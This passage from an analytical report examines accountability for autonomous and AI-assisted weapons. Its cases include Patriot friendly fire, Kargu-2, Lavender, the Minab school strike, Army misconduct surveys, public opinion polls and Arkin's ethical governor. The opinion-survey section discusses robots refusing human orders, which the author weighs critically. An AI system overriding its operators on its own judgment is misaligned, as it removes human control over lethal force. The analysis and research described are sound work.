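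In the F/A-18 case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not explain how. Hawley thought the recommended reprimand was unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the command apparently did not follow the board's recommendation. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

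After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

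The US Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, defending an aircraft carrier against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, shot down a US F/A-18 after its crew took it for a cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a call over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which landed safely, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ attributes the incidents to several factors, including the stress of a fierce battle, so they are not clear evidence of automation bias. This time the commander lost his post, and the Navy declined to say what else it had done to hold people accountable.

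### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from a few sentences in a 548-page report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, published in March 2021. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that loiters over an area before it attacks. In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government was driving the forces of General Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage.

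Because the panel wrote "or," it may have meant that ordinary remotely controlled drones carried out some or all of the attacks. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which describes what they could do but not what they did to a particular convoy. An operator might also have chosen a target before the link went down.

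News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a copy of a New York Times article, notes that the panel did not report any casualties and that the UN declined to comment. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the panel implied that soldiers had probably died, but treats the attack as unconfirmed. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, takes the report as proof that autonomous weapons had been used there.

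The manufacturer's statements do not settle the question either. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* cited STM as saying that the Kargu used machine learning to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that, after the UN report came out, STM denied the drone could strike autonomously. A company has reason to make its drone sound advanced when seeking buyers and to stress human control when accused of selling killer robots.

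An outside investigator would find it difficult to prove that nobody decided on an attack. She could identify a Kargu-2 from its remains beside a burnt lorry, but the remains would look much the same if an operator had steered it. She would need the drone's internal logs, a recording of its radio link or the testimony of whoever launched it. The panel's passage contains none of these. It is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was in use in Libya, weak evidence that one selected its own target, and no evidence that one killed anybody by doing so. There is also no named operator or commander who could answer for an error.

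### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises a different problem because the software recommended targets but did not fire weapons. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The investigation* describes the result as a controversial multiplication of targets. The most detailed account came from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for the magazine +972 in April 2024. They told him a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

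People still approved the attacks, according to Abraham's sources, but some spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the military knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that error rate and the reported total are both right, the program would have marked around 3,700 people wrongly. Checking that a target was a man would catch very few of these errors, so I think "approval" is too generous a word for this step.

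The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The similar accounts of six insiders are better evidence than the UN panel's few sentences about the Kargu-2, but the insiders were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the military's records. Even if the accounts are accurate, they do not show how many deaths resulted from the software's mistakes, since officers could also choose the wrong target without it. Abraham's report does not identify anyone the military punished for approving a bad recommendation.

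### Guided drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video feed, and a jammer near the target can cut the radio link just before impact. With autonomous final guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at that vehicle until it hits.

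In this arrangement a person selects and approves the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. If the software loses the marked truck behind a tree in the final seconds and fixes on a similar truck on the other side, the operator may have no link through which to stop the weapon. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in a US missile strike on an Iranian school.

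There is good evidence that armies in Ukraine use final guidance, but much less about how often it goes wrong. Manufacturers advertise successful tests, and military units are more likely to publish videos of hits than of misses. Viewers also cannot reliably tell from a video whether a drone followed a target its operator marked or found the target by itself. Claims that fully autonomous drones are in regular use therefore need more support than footage of an impact.

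Armed ground robots have also advanced since the Army weighed SWORDS down with sandbags. In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. Both brigades were describing their own victories, so some caution about the details is sensible. Soldiers operated these robots remotely, so responsibility for a wrongful shot would start with them and their commanders. Without records of failed attacks, it is hard to tell whether anyone in either army has been held accountable for a software error.

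### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen in advance, so the dispute over AI concerns how the school became a target.

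The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. But the note went into a separate system, as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* explains, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

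When the Trump administration ordered an air assault on Iran, planners had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site of the Minab school strike.

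Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the planners showed a slightly different kind of automation bias from the Patriot crews, who believed a false warning. The planners would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was good. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for such flaws.

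Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This account fits less well with too much trust in software, since it describes officials ignoring a computer's warnings, but both accounts could be true if different people used different systems. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people, and noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

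The evidence that the US fired the missiles is strong, because analysts identified Tomahawk fragments at the site and Iran does not have that weapon. The evidence about AI is weaker, because Hindustan Times, Zee News and The Free Press Journal all relied on one Bloomberg investigation with anonymous sources, so they do not confirm each other. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, but that Claude, a language model from Anthropic that works with Maven, does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered system.

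The legal criticism does not depend on settling that point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires whether or not planners use software. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

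Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the US was responsible. As of 21 September 2026, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. The head of Central Command promised Congress transparency in May, but the Pentagon had not released its investigation, which the officials said had been nearly complete for several months.

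## Surveys of soldiers' conduct and of public opinion on robot weapons

US troops in Iraq also mistreated civilians when no software was involved. The Army surveyed troops about this in 2006, and their answers became evidence in the debate over armed robots because Ronald Arkin and others argue that a robot could behave better than the soldiers surveyed. Other researchers asked roboticists, soldiers and the public whether they would accept such a robot, and whom they would blame if it killed the wrong person.

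### The Army's survey of 2006

From 2003 the Army sent Mental Health Advisory Teams to Iraq to find out how its troops were coping. The fourth team was the first to ask about battlefield ethics, which it did at the request of commanders there. Between August and October 2006 it collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Cooper, Newton and Yarvis explain in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* that the Army mailed the forms to Iraq, where each unit's own mental-health staff handed them out.

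About 10 percent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) defines this as unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) also includes theft. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and more than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About a third of the troops had insulted or cursed at civilians, according to the Sun Journal.

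According to *Time*, 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. But *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), a study in *The Lancet* that reprints the soldiers' answers, puts the figure for soldiers at 44 percent. It also lists 13 percent of soldiers as having damaged property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with an overall mistreatment rate of 10 percent unless almost no Marines mistreated anyone. The reason for these differences is unclear. It seems safe to say that at least one soldier in ten admitted to mistreatment, and that roughly half would not have reported a killing.

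Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, presented the results at the Pentagon in May 2007. She said that anger was a normal reaction for troops who had seen their friends killed, and that those who had such thoughts did not act on them and mistreat noncombatants. Yet Wood's article, which reports her remarks, also gives the 10 percent figure for mistreatment. Pollock may have been thinking only of torture, since she added, "They're not torturing the people." But the published results on torture cover what troops would allow, which is no evidence of whether they have taken part in it.

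The 10 percent figure probably overstates the rate for all US troops in Iraq, because officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat. It may well be too low for the units surveyed, since some soldiers will have kept quiet even on an anonymous form. Because the question included the phrase "when it was not necessary", a soldier could also answer no if he thought the man he kicked had deserved it. Warner and colleagues explain that the wording was deliberately a little subjective to encourage honest answers.

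### Later surveys and ethics training

A fifth team repeated the questions in the autumn of 2007. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) describes unethical behaviour as largely unchanged since 2006, apart from a fall in reports of "modifying" the rules of engagement. Soldiers were no more willing to report each other, and on some questions they were less willing. They rated their ethics training as more adequate, however, which suggests that soldiers can approve of a course without behaving better after it.

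Congress had asked for a plan to deal with the 2006 findings. In response, the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covered ways to improve ethics training. By then the general commanding US forces in central Iraq had ordered his own programme. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start a discussion.

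Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first, of 397, had answered the 2007 survey before the training, and the second, of 421, answered about three months after it.

| Soldiers who said that they | All units surveyed, 2006 | All units surveyed, 2007 | One brigade, before training | Same brigade, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed at noncombatants | 37% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
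| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| belonged to a unit that ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% | 42% | 64% |

The fall in property damage is too large to be chance, although the fall in hitting and kicking might be. Whether the training caused the improvement is less certain. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers whose own commanders had just told them what was right may have become more careful about what they reported. Warner and colleagues argue that conduct would otherwise have got worse, because in the 2007 survey soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct. But the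 Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General found that behaviour improved in the last four months of a deployment. Soldiers in the second sample answered around the tenth to twelfth month of a 15-month tour, so timing may account for a little of the change.

The causes of misconduct matter to the argument about robots because a robot does not get angry. In 2006, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and Harben reports the same for heavy combat and for signs of a mental-health problem. These factors tend to occur together, so Warner and colleagues tried to separate the effects of some of them in the sample surveyed after the training. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress had about four times the odds of mistreating someone as soldiers without them, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted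 for combat and other factors.

Only combat exposure remained a statistically significant predictor of mistreatment. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds by about 7 percent, so ten extra points would roughly double them. However, only 28 soldiers in that sample had mistreated anyone, which is very few for a model with nine variables. The model also did not include anger.

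### Whether the surveys favour robots

The Army's surveys cannot show whether robots would treat civilians better than soldiers do, even though a robot would have no dead friends to avenge. The surveys did not measure robots, and their data on soldiers are unsuitable for the comparison. A fair test would put soldiers and robots in front of the same approaching cars and count the wrongful shots per car. The Army instead counted soldiers who had misbehaved at least once, so a soldier who kicked one civilian in nine months counts the same as one who did it every day. There is also no record of how many civilians either soldier met.

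Most of the misconduct in the surveys, such as cursing and theft, is also a poor guide to the harm an armed robot might do. A robot would do neither, but it might shoot a family because the driver was slow to brake, and the published questions do not cover honest mistakes like that. The Patriot computer did not classify the Tornado as a missile out of anger. Removing anger would eliminate one cause of civilian deaths but not misidentification, which could become more or less common depending on how good the sensors and software are.

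Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove the soldiers who behave well. Before the training, 5 percent of the soldiers in the brigade said they had stopped a member of their unit from mistreating a noncombatant. A robot that recorded what it saw could perhaps prevent some mistreatment, and the recordings would be valuable because so few soldiers would report a comrade. But a camera could make the same recordings without controlling a weapon.

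The surveys do support the more modest claim that soldiers under stress fall well short of the law. The training results suggest that a short session may close some of that gap. If an hour or so of film clips and discussion cut property damage by more than half, or even by a quarter, a robot's designers should have to compare their robot with soldiers who have had the training.

### Moshkina and Arkin's survey of 2007

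Arkin also ran an online survey to find out what people would accept, working with Lilia Moshkina, a colleague at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as part of his research for the Army. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, they asked about a human soldier, a robot that serves as an "extension" of a soldier who controls it, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. The second is what this report calls a remotely controlled robot.

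The 430 people whose answers Moshkina and Arkin could use are not a representative sample of any population. They volunteered after seeing a notice in a robotics newsletter, a magazine article or an online group. Some had more than one kind of relevant experience: 54 percent had worked in robotics research, 30 percent had military experience and 16 percent had worked in policymaking, while 27 percent had none of these. Moshkina and Arkin also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Another 87 people began the survey but did not finish, most often stopping where the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began. Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the people who stayed were probably more comfortable with armed robots than those who left.

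Even in this group, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Averaged over six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, 85 percent found it acceptable to use a human soldier, 73 percent a remotely controlled robot and 51 percent an autonomous one. Support varied widely by role. For reconnaissance, 85 percent accepted an autonomous robot, compared with 91 percent for a soldier. For crowd control, which involves facing civilians, only 30 percent accepted an autonomous robot, compared with 78 percent for a soldier.

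When a second set of questions specifically mentioned taking human life, acceptance dropped to 68 percent for the soldier, 56 percent for the remotely controlled robot and 33 percent for the autonomous one. In the questions about roles, respondents were asked to assume that the autonomous robot followed the same rules of engagement as a soldier. Many people who rejected the robot may therefore have had objections that better software would not resolve, though some may simply not have believed the assumption. In a separate paper, Moshkina and Arkin found that the roboticists who grew up in the United States were more accepting of soldiers and both kinds of robot than those who grew up elsewhere.

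The respondents also rated how responsible various parties would be for a lethal mistake, and could blame any number of them. The figures are the shares who held each party "significantly" or "very significantly" responsible.

| Party | Mistake by a soldier | Mistake by a remotely controlled robot | Mistake by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier, or the soldier in control | 86% | 89% | not an option |
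| Higher-level military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | not an option | about 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | not an option | 18% | 41% |

Remote control made almost no difference to the soldier's share of the blame. The respondents treated the robot much as they would treat a rifle, which fits the way the Army used robots in Iraq. When the robot was autonomous and there was no soldier to blame, they blamed commanders a little more and designers much more. Most evidently thought somebody was responsible for an autonomous robot's mistake, but they agreed less about who, since no party came close to the 89 percent for a soldier at the controls.

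Some of the 41 percent who blamed the robot may have believed that it deserved punishment, while others may have meant only that a fault in it caused the death, in the way people blame a worn tyre for a crash. People with military experience were the least likely to blame the robot, at 33 percent.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that a robot may refuse an unethical order from a human, and 25 percent disagreed. Support was lowest among respondents with policymaking experience, at 49 percent. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people may care more that a robot behaves ethically than that it stays under human control, but this infers rather a lot from the answers. Most people will want an unethical order refused. An officer in the field also has to worry that a robot will misread the scene and refuse a lawful order, and respondents who approve of refusing unethical orders have not necessarily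 accepted that risk.

Sixty-six percent of respondents said that robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and only 2 percent said lower. Fifty-three percent considered saving civilian lives a significant benefit of military robots, but 67 percent considered the risk to civilian lives a significant concern, so some respondents must have held both views. Sixty-nine percent expected robots to make wars easier to start, which is a reason to object to them even if every robot obeys the law perfectly.

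### How the wording changes the answer

Opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes base a legal argument on public opinion. The Martens clause of the Hague Conventions refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" as a guide where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons might fail this test when it called for a ban on them. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist (not the Julie Carpenter who interviewed bomb-disposal technicians), decided to find out what the public thought.

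In 2013 she asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and why, and described the results on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. A majority opposed the weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel in the sample. People who were unsure leaned towards caution. In their written explanations, most supporters wanted to protect American forces, and very few mentioned protecting civilians, although that is the main moral argument for building an ethical robot. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, and some feared machines running out of control.

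Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, thought that people who answer such a question "in a vacuum" may change their minds when they hear what the weapon is for. In a 2016 paper, he put a version of Carpenter's question to one group and found 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favour and the rest unsure. He told others to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and they were less opposed. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

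Carpenter objected that he had led his respondents towards the answer. He had given them reasons to like the weapons and none to dislike them, such as civilian deaths or a malfunction. She also argued that a conscience is supposed to hold out against convenience, so learning that people will drop a moral objection for a practical gain reveals little about the objection itself. In her reading, half of his respondents stayed strongly opposed even after he told them to assume that the weapons were necessary and effective. (That is no lower than the 48 percent in his first group, so the two figures probably do not measure quite the same thing.)

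She seems right that the scenarios were one-sided. Her preference for giving respondents no context is harder to accept, because they will supply their own, which for many may come from films. Studying what changes people's minds is also legitimate, as long as nobody presents the changed views as people's original ones. Moshkina and Arkin had lowered acceptance of an autonomous robot from 51 to 33 percent largely by mentioning that it would kill people, so no single percentage from either side should be given much weight.

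Polls on drones are just as sensitive to wording. On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter cites a study by Sarah Kreps, who found that many of these polls were worded as if drone strikes were legal and effective. Support dropped when the questions omitted those assumptions, and dropped further when they mentioned civilian casualties.

The broadest recent evidence comes from a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

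The automatic defence system had the least support in all nine countries. Support was lower for lethal uses and for uses that didn't require human approval, and lowest when both were true. Still, the ratings were not very hostile, and the United Kingdom was the only country where the automatic system's average (3.89) fell below the middle of the scale. (The paper at one point gives the middle as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question also described a defensive weapon, and Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger opposition on principle to an offensive one.

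The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses of military AI taken together, although the researchers had expected people who hold it to oppose military AI in general. The belief did predict opposition to the automatic lethal system, though much less strongly than a belief that AI benefits society predicted support for it. So a person may reject the autonomous checkpoint gun on principle and have no objection to software that proposes targets to a human. That combination is uncomfortable after Gaza and Minab, where the dispute is about such software. Ipsos finished its interviews a month before the Minab strike, and the survey did not include Ukraine, Israel or Iran, where people have the most direct experience of these weapons.

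### Why opinion cannot settle responsibility

Public opinion has a proper role in deciding whether an army should have autonomous weapons at all. Voters pay for the weapons and soldiers have to serve beside them, so a democratic government that ignores both groups will have trouble keeping the weapons in use. Opinion can also affect the law, by persuading governments to agree to a treaty or, if the Martens clause argument works, by helping to show that a weapon is unacceptable before any treaty exists. A court applying the clause would still need to decide whose conscience counts and how to measure it. An online survey of a thousand Americans is poor evidence of the conscience of humanity, and it leaves out the people of Minab, who have at least as much at stake.

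Responsibility for a particular death depends on facts that poll respondents do not have. In the case of Lieutenant White, they would need to know what the tactical director ordered, whether he knew that the batteries were in automatic mode, and what the Army had taught him about false tracks. Someone who learned these facts might reasonably change her mind about him, and an earlier poll would give her no reason to reconsider, because the number of people who agree with a charge is not evidence that it is true.

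Public opinion cannot give a robot the capacities it would need to bear blame. Even if the share of people who hold the robot responsible rose from 41 percent to 90, the robot would be no more able to understand a charge, regret what it did or compensate a family.

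## The ethical governor: a design for a robot that obeys the laws of war

In 2006 the US Army Research Office began funding a three-year project at the Georgia Institute of Technology on armed robots that would choose their own targets while obeying the law of war. The project consisted of the 2007 opinion survey and software that Arkin and Moshkina, in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, called an "artificial conscience". They argued that robots could ultimately be more humane than human beings in war. Their proposed name for such robots, "humane-oids", did not catch on.

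The project was small, with a staff equivalent to about two full-time people. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, lists three graduate students working half time, an undergraduate working a little over a third of full time and Arkin himself at a tenth. The team wrote three programs and demonstrated them in simulation. The ethical governor can block a shot before the robot fires. The ethical adaptor switches off some of the robot's weapons after an attack has done more harm than expected. The responsibility advisor requires a named person to accept responsibility before the mission begins.

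### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin claims that a robot could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to be perfect. He quotes the Army's 2006 survey of misconduct in Iraq to show how much room there is for improvement. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why a robot could do better.

Arkin's most persuasive reason for autonomy is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who is unsure about a speeding car has to weigh the driver's life against her own. A robot could wait for a clearer view, and if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose a machine. But a soldier who operates a gun remotely from a bunker is fairly safe too, so the argument supports keeping people away from the barrier but does not obviously support autonomy. Arkin partly answers this by arguing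 that killing from far away can detach people from what they are doing, and he mentions drone operators in Nevada who drop bombs on Afghanistan and Iraq. That worry seems to apply more to them than to a soldier in a bunker within sight of the road.

An autonomous robot would not necessarily sacrifice itself either. The autonomous robots that Arkin and Moshkina described in 2007 included one that used lethal force to protect itself. Two years later, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insisted that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own existence, though it might still fire to defend soldiers under attack. At a checkpoint with soldiers behind the barrier, that exception could allow the robot to fire on many of the cars that approach.

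Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people do, such as radar that penetrates walls and devices that detect ground vibrations. These would help a robot find the people inside a house, but it is much less clear that they would help it work out which of those people were fighters.

Robots do not get angry or frightened, and Arkin thinks this would prevent some atrocities. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012), a British professor of robotics and artificial intelligence, objects to this way of talking because praising robots "designed without emotions" suggests they would otherwise have some. When a Pentagon official said that robots are not afraid and do not forget their orders, Sharkey replied that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

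A weightier objection is that feelings also hold soldiers back. Arkin himself cites a claim from the Second World War that only 15 percent of 400 men sampled had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure, but a robot would lack any reluctance to kill, just as it lacks anger. If that reluctance is at all common among soldiers, robots would kill some people whom soldiers would have spared.

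People under stress tend to fit new information into the story they already believe, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfilment". He cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and says that robots need not share this weakness. But they may have a similar one, as the Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as a missile and could not detect that the classification made little sense.

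His fifth reason is that a robot can combine information from many sources far faster than a person. This helps only if the sources are independent and up to date. The planners of the Minab strike had software that combined sources quickly, but their target list still showed a school as a military site. Speed also leaves a supervisor less time to step in.

Finally, Arkin suggests that a robot working beside soldiers could report their misconduct and that its presence alone might restrain them, though an unarmed robot could do both.

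Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. The brigade that received ethics training in Iraq improved, which suggests he is a bit too pessimistic. But his reasons show how a robot might avoid certain human failings. Whether it would avoid enough of them to outweigh its own failings depends on how well it works.

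### How the governor works

A robot's behavioural controller turns information from the sensors into actions, such as turning left or releasing a bomb. Arkin's team placed the governor between the controller and the robot's motors and weapons, so that every lethal action the controller generates has to pass through it. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. Because the governor is a separate component, engineers could in principle add it to a robot that somebody else had designed.

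In the team's notation, P is the set of all possible responses and ρ is the response that the controller proposes. Some responses in P are both lethal and unethical, and none of these may reach the weapons. If ρ is one of them, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the robot does not fire. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allow the governor to substitute an acceptable alternative. This defines what the governor must achieve but not how to identify the lethal and unethical responses, which is the hard part.

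For each possible target, the robot's perception system has to supply a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. Planners set a threshold for each class before the mission. Suppose they choose 95 percent for combatants. If the software labels a man a combatant with 90 percent certainty, the robot may not fire at him, though it can move or keep watching to get a better reading. Even if the percentages are accurate, one in 20 people who only just reach the threshold will be a civilian, and a human has to decide whether that is acceptable.

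The governor next turns the information from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is in a kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It compares these statements with coded rules. Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation, and includes a description for people and a logical form for the computer. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". It applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

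Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory, which can hold both prohibitions and obligations.

The governor can permit an attack only while commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

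1. Check that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, do not fire.
2. Test every active prohibition. If even one applies, do not fire. If the target is a person who has surrendered or is wounded, reclassify him as a noncombatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise, report the problem and make a new plan.
3. Look for an active obligation to fire. If there is none, do not fire, and continue the mission.
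4. Search for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. If there is none, do not fire.
5. Fire, and report.

The governor repeats the steps with fresh evidence whenever the controller proposes an action. Their order reflects two ways of thinking about ethics. The prohibitions come first and hold whatever the consequences, so no military advantage can justify bombing a hospital. The software weighs an attack's harms against its benefits only if the attack violates no prohibition.

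All of the tests default to holding fire, which is sensible, but some mistakes in the rules are more dangerous than others. If a programmer leaves out an obligation, the robot will not fire when it should, but if she leaves out a prohibition, or the map leaves out a hospital, the test in step 2 will not stop an attack that it should.

### An obligation is a duty to fire

In Arkin's design, an obligation is a duty to shoot, which comes from the mission's rules of engagement. His team gives the example "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Duties to spare civilians, which are what people probably think of as a military robot's ethical obligations, are classed as prohibitions.

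Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should kill only when the law of war permits it and the mission's orders require it. The law might allow an attack on a lorry full of enemy soldiers, but unless the orders require the attack, the robot must let the lorry go. Arkin and colleagues add this condition partly because it makes responsibility easier to trace, since one person wrote the order, another translated it into code, and an operator accepted it before the mission.

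This makes the robot more restrained than a soldier in one way and less in another. A soldier can fire at a lawful target that her orders never mentioned, and the robot cannot. But she can also let a lawful target escape because she thinks the killing would be pointless, and the design leaves the robot no room to do that. Once an attack has passed all the tests, the robot fires unless an operator stops it. The need for an obligation also adds little protection if the obligation is a broad one, since every enemy convoy satisfies a rule that enemy convoys must be engaged. (Whether a machine that follows such a rule has an obligation in the ordinary sense is a separate question, and a philosophical one.)

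### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs of about 500 pounds each. The drone flew a set route over two kill zones. For the demonstration, its controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, so without the governor the drone would have attacked all of them.

In the simpler scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and the software has identified them with enough certainty. But the programmers had listed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack without evaluating how many soldiers are there or how important they are, and reports the rule responsible to the human commander.

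The team took the idea from an event in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reproduced a decision that people had already made without it. The coded rule is also simpler than the law, which does not forbid every attack near a landmark. Under the law, cultural property can also lose its protection if an enemy uses it for military purposes. Forbidding too many attacks spares lives in the short run, but an enemy who worked out the rule could meet in cemeteries to avoid being attacked.

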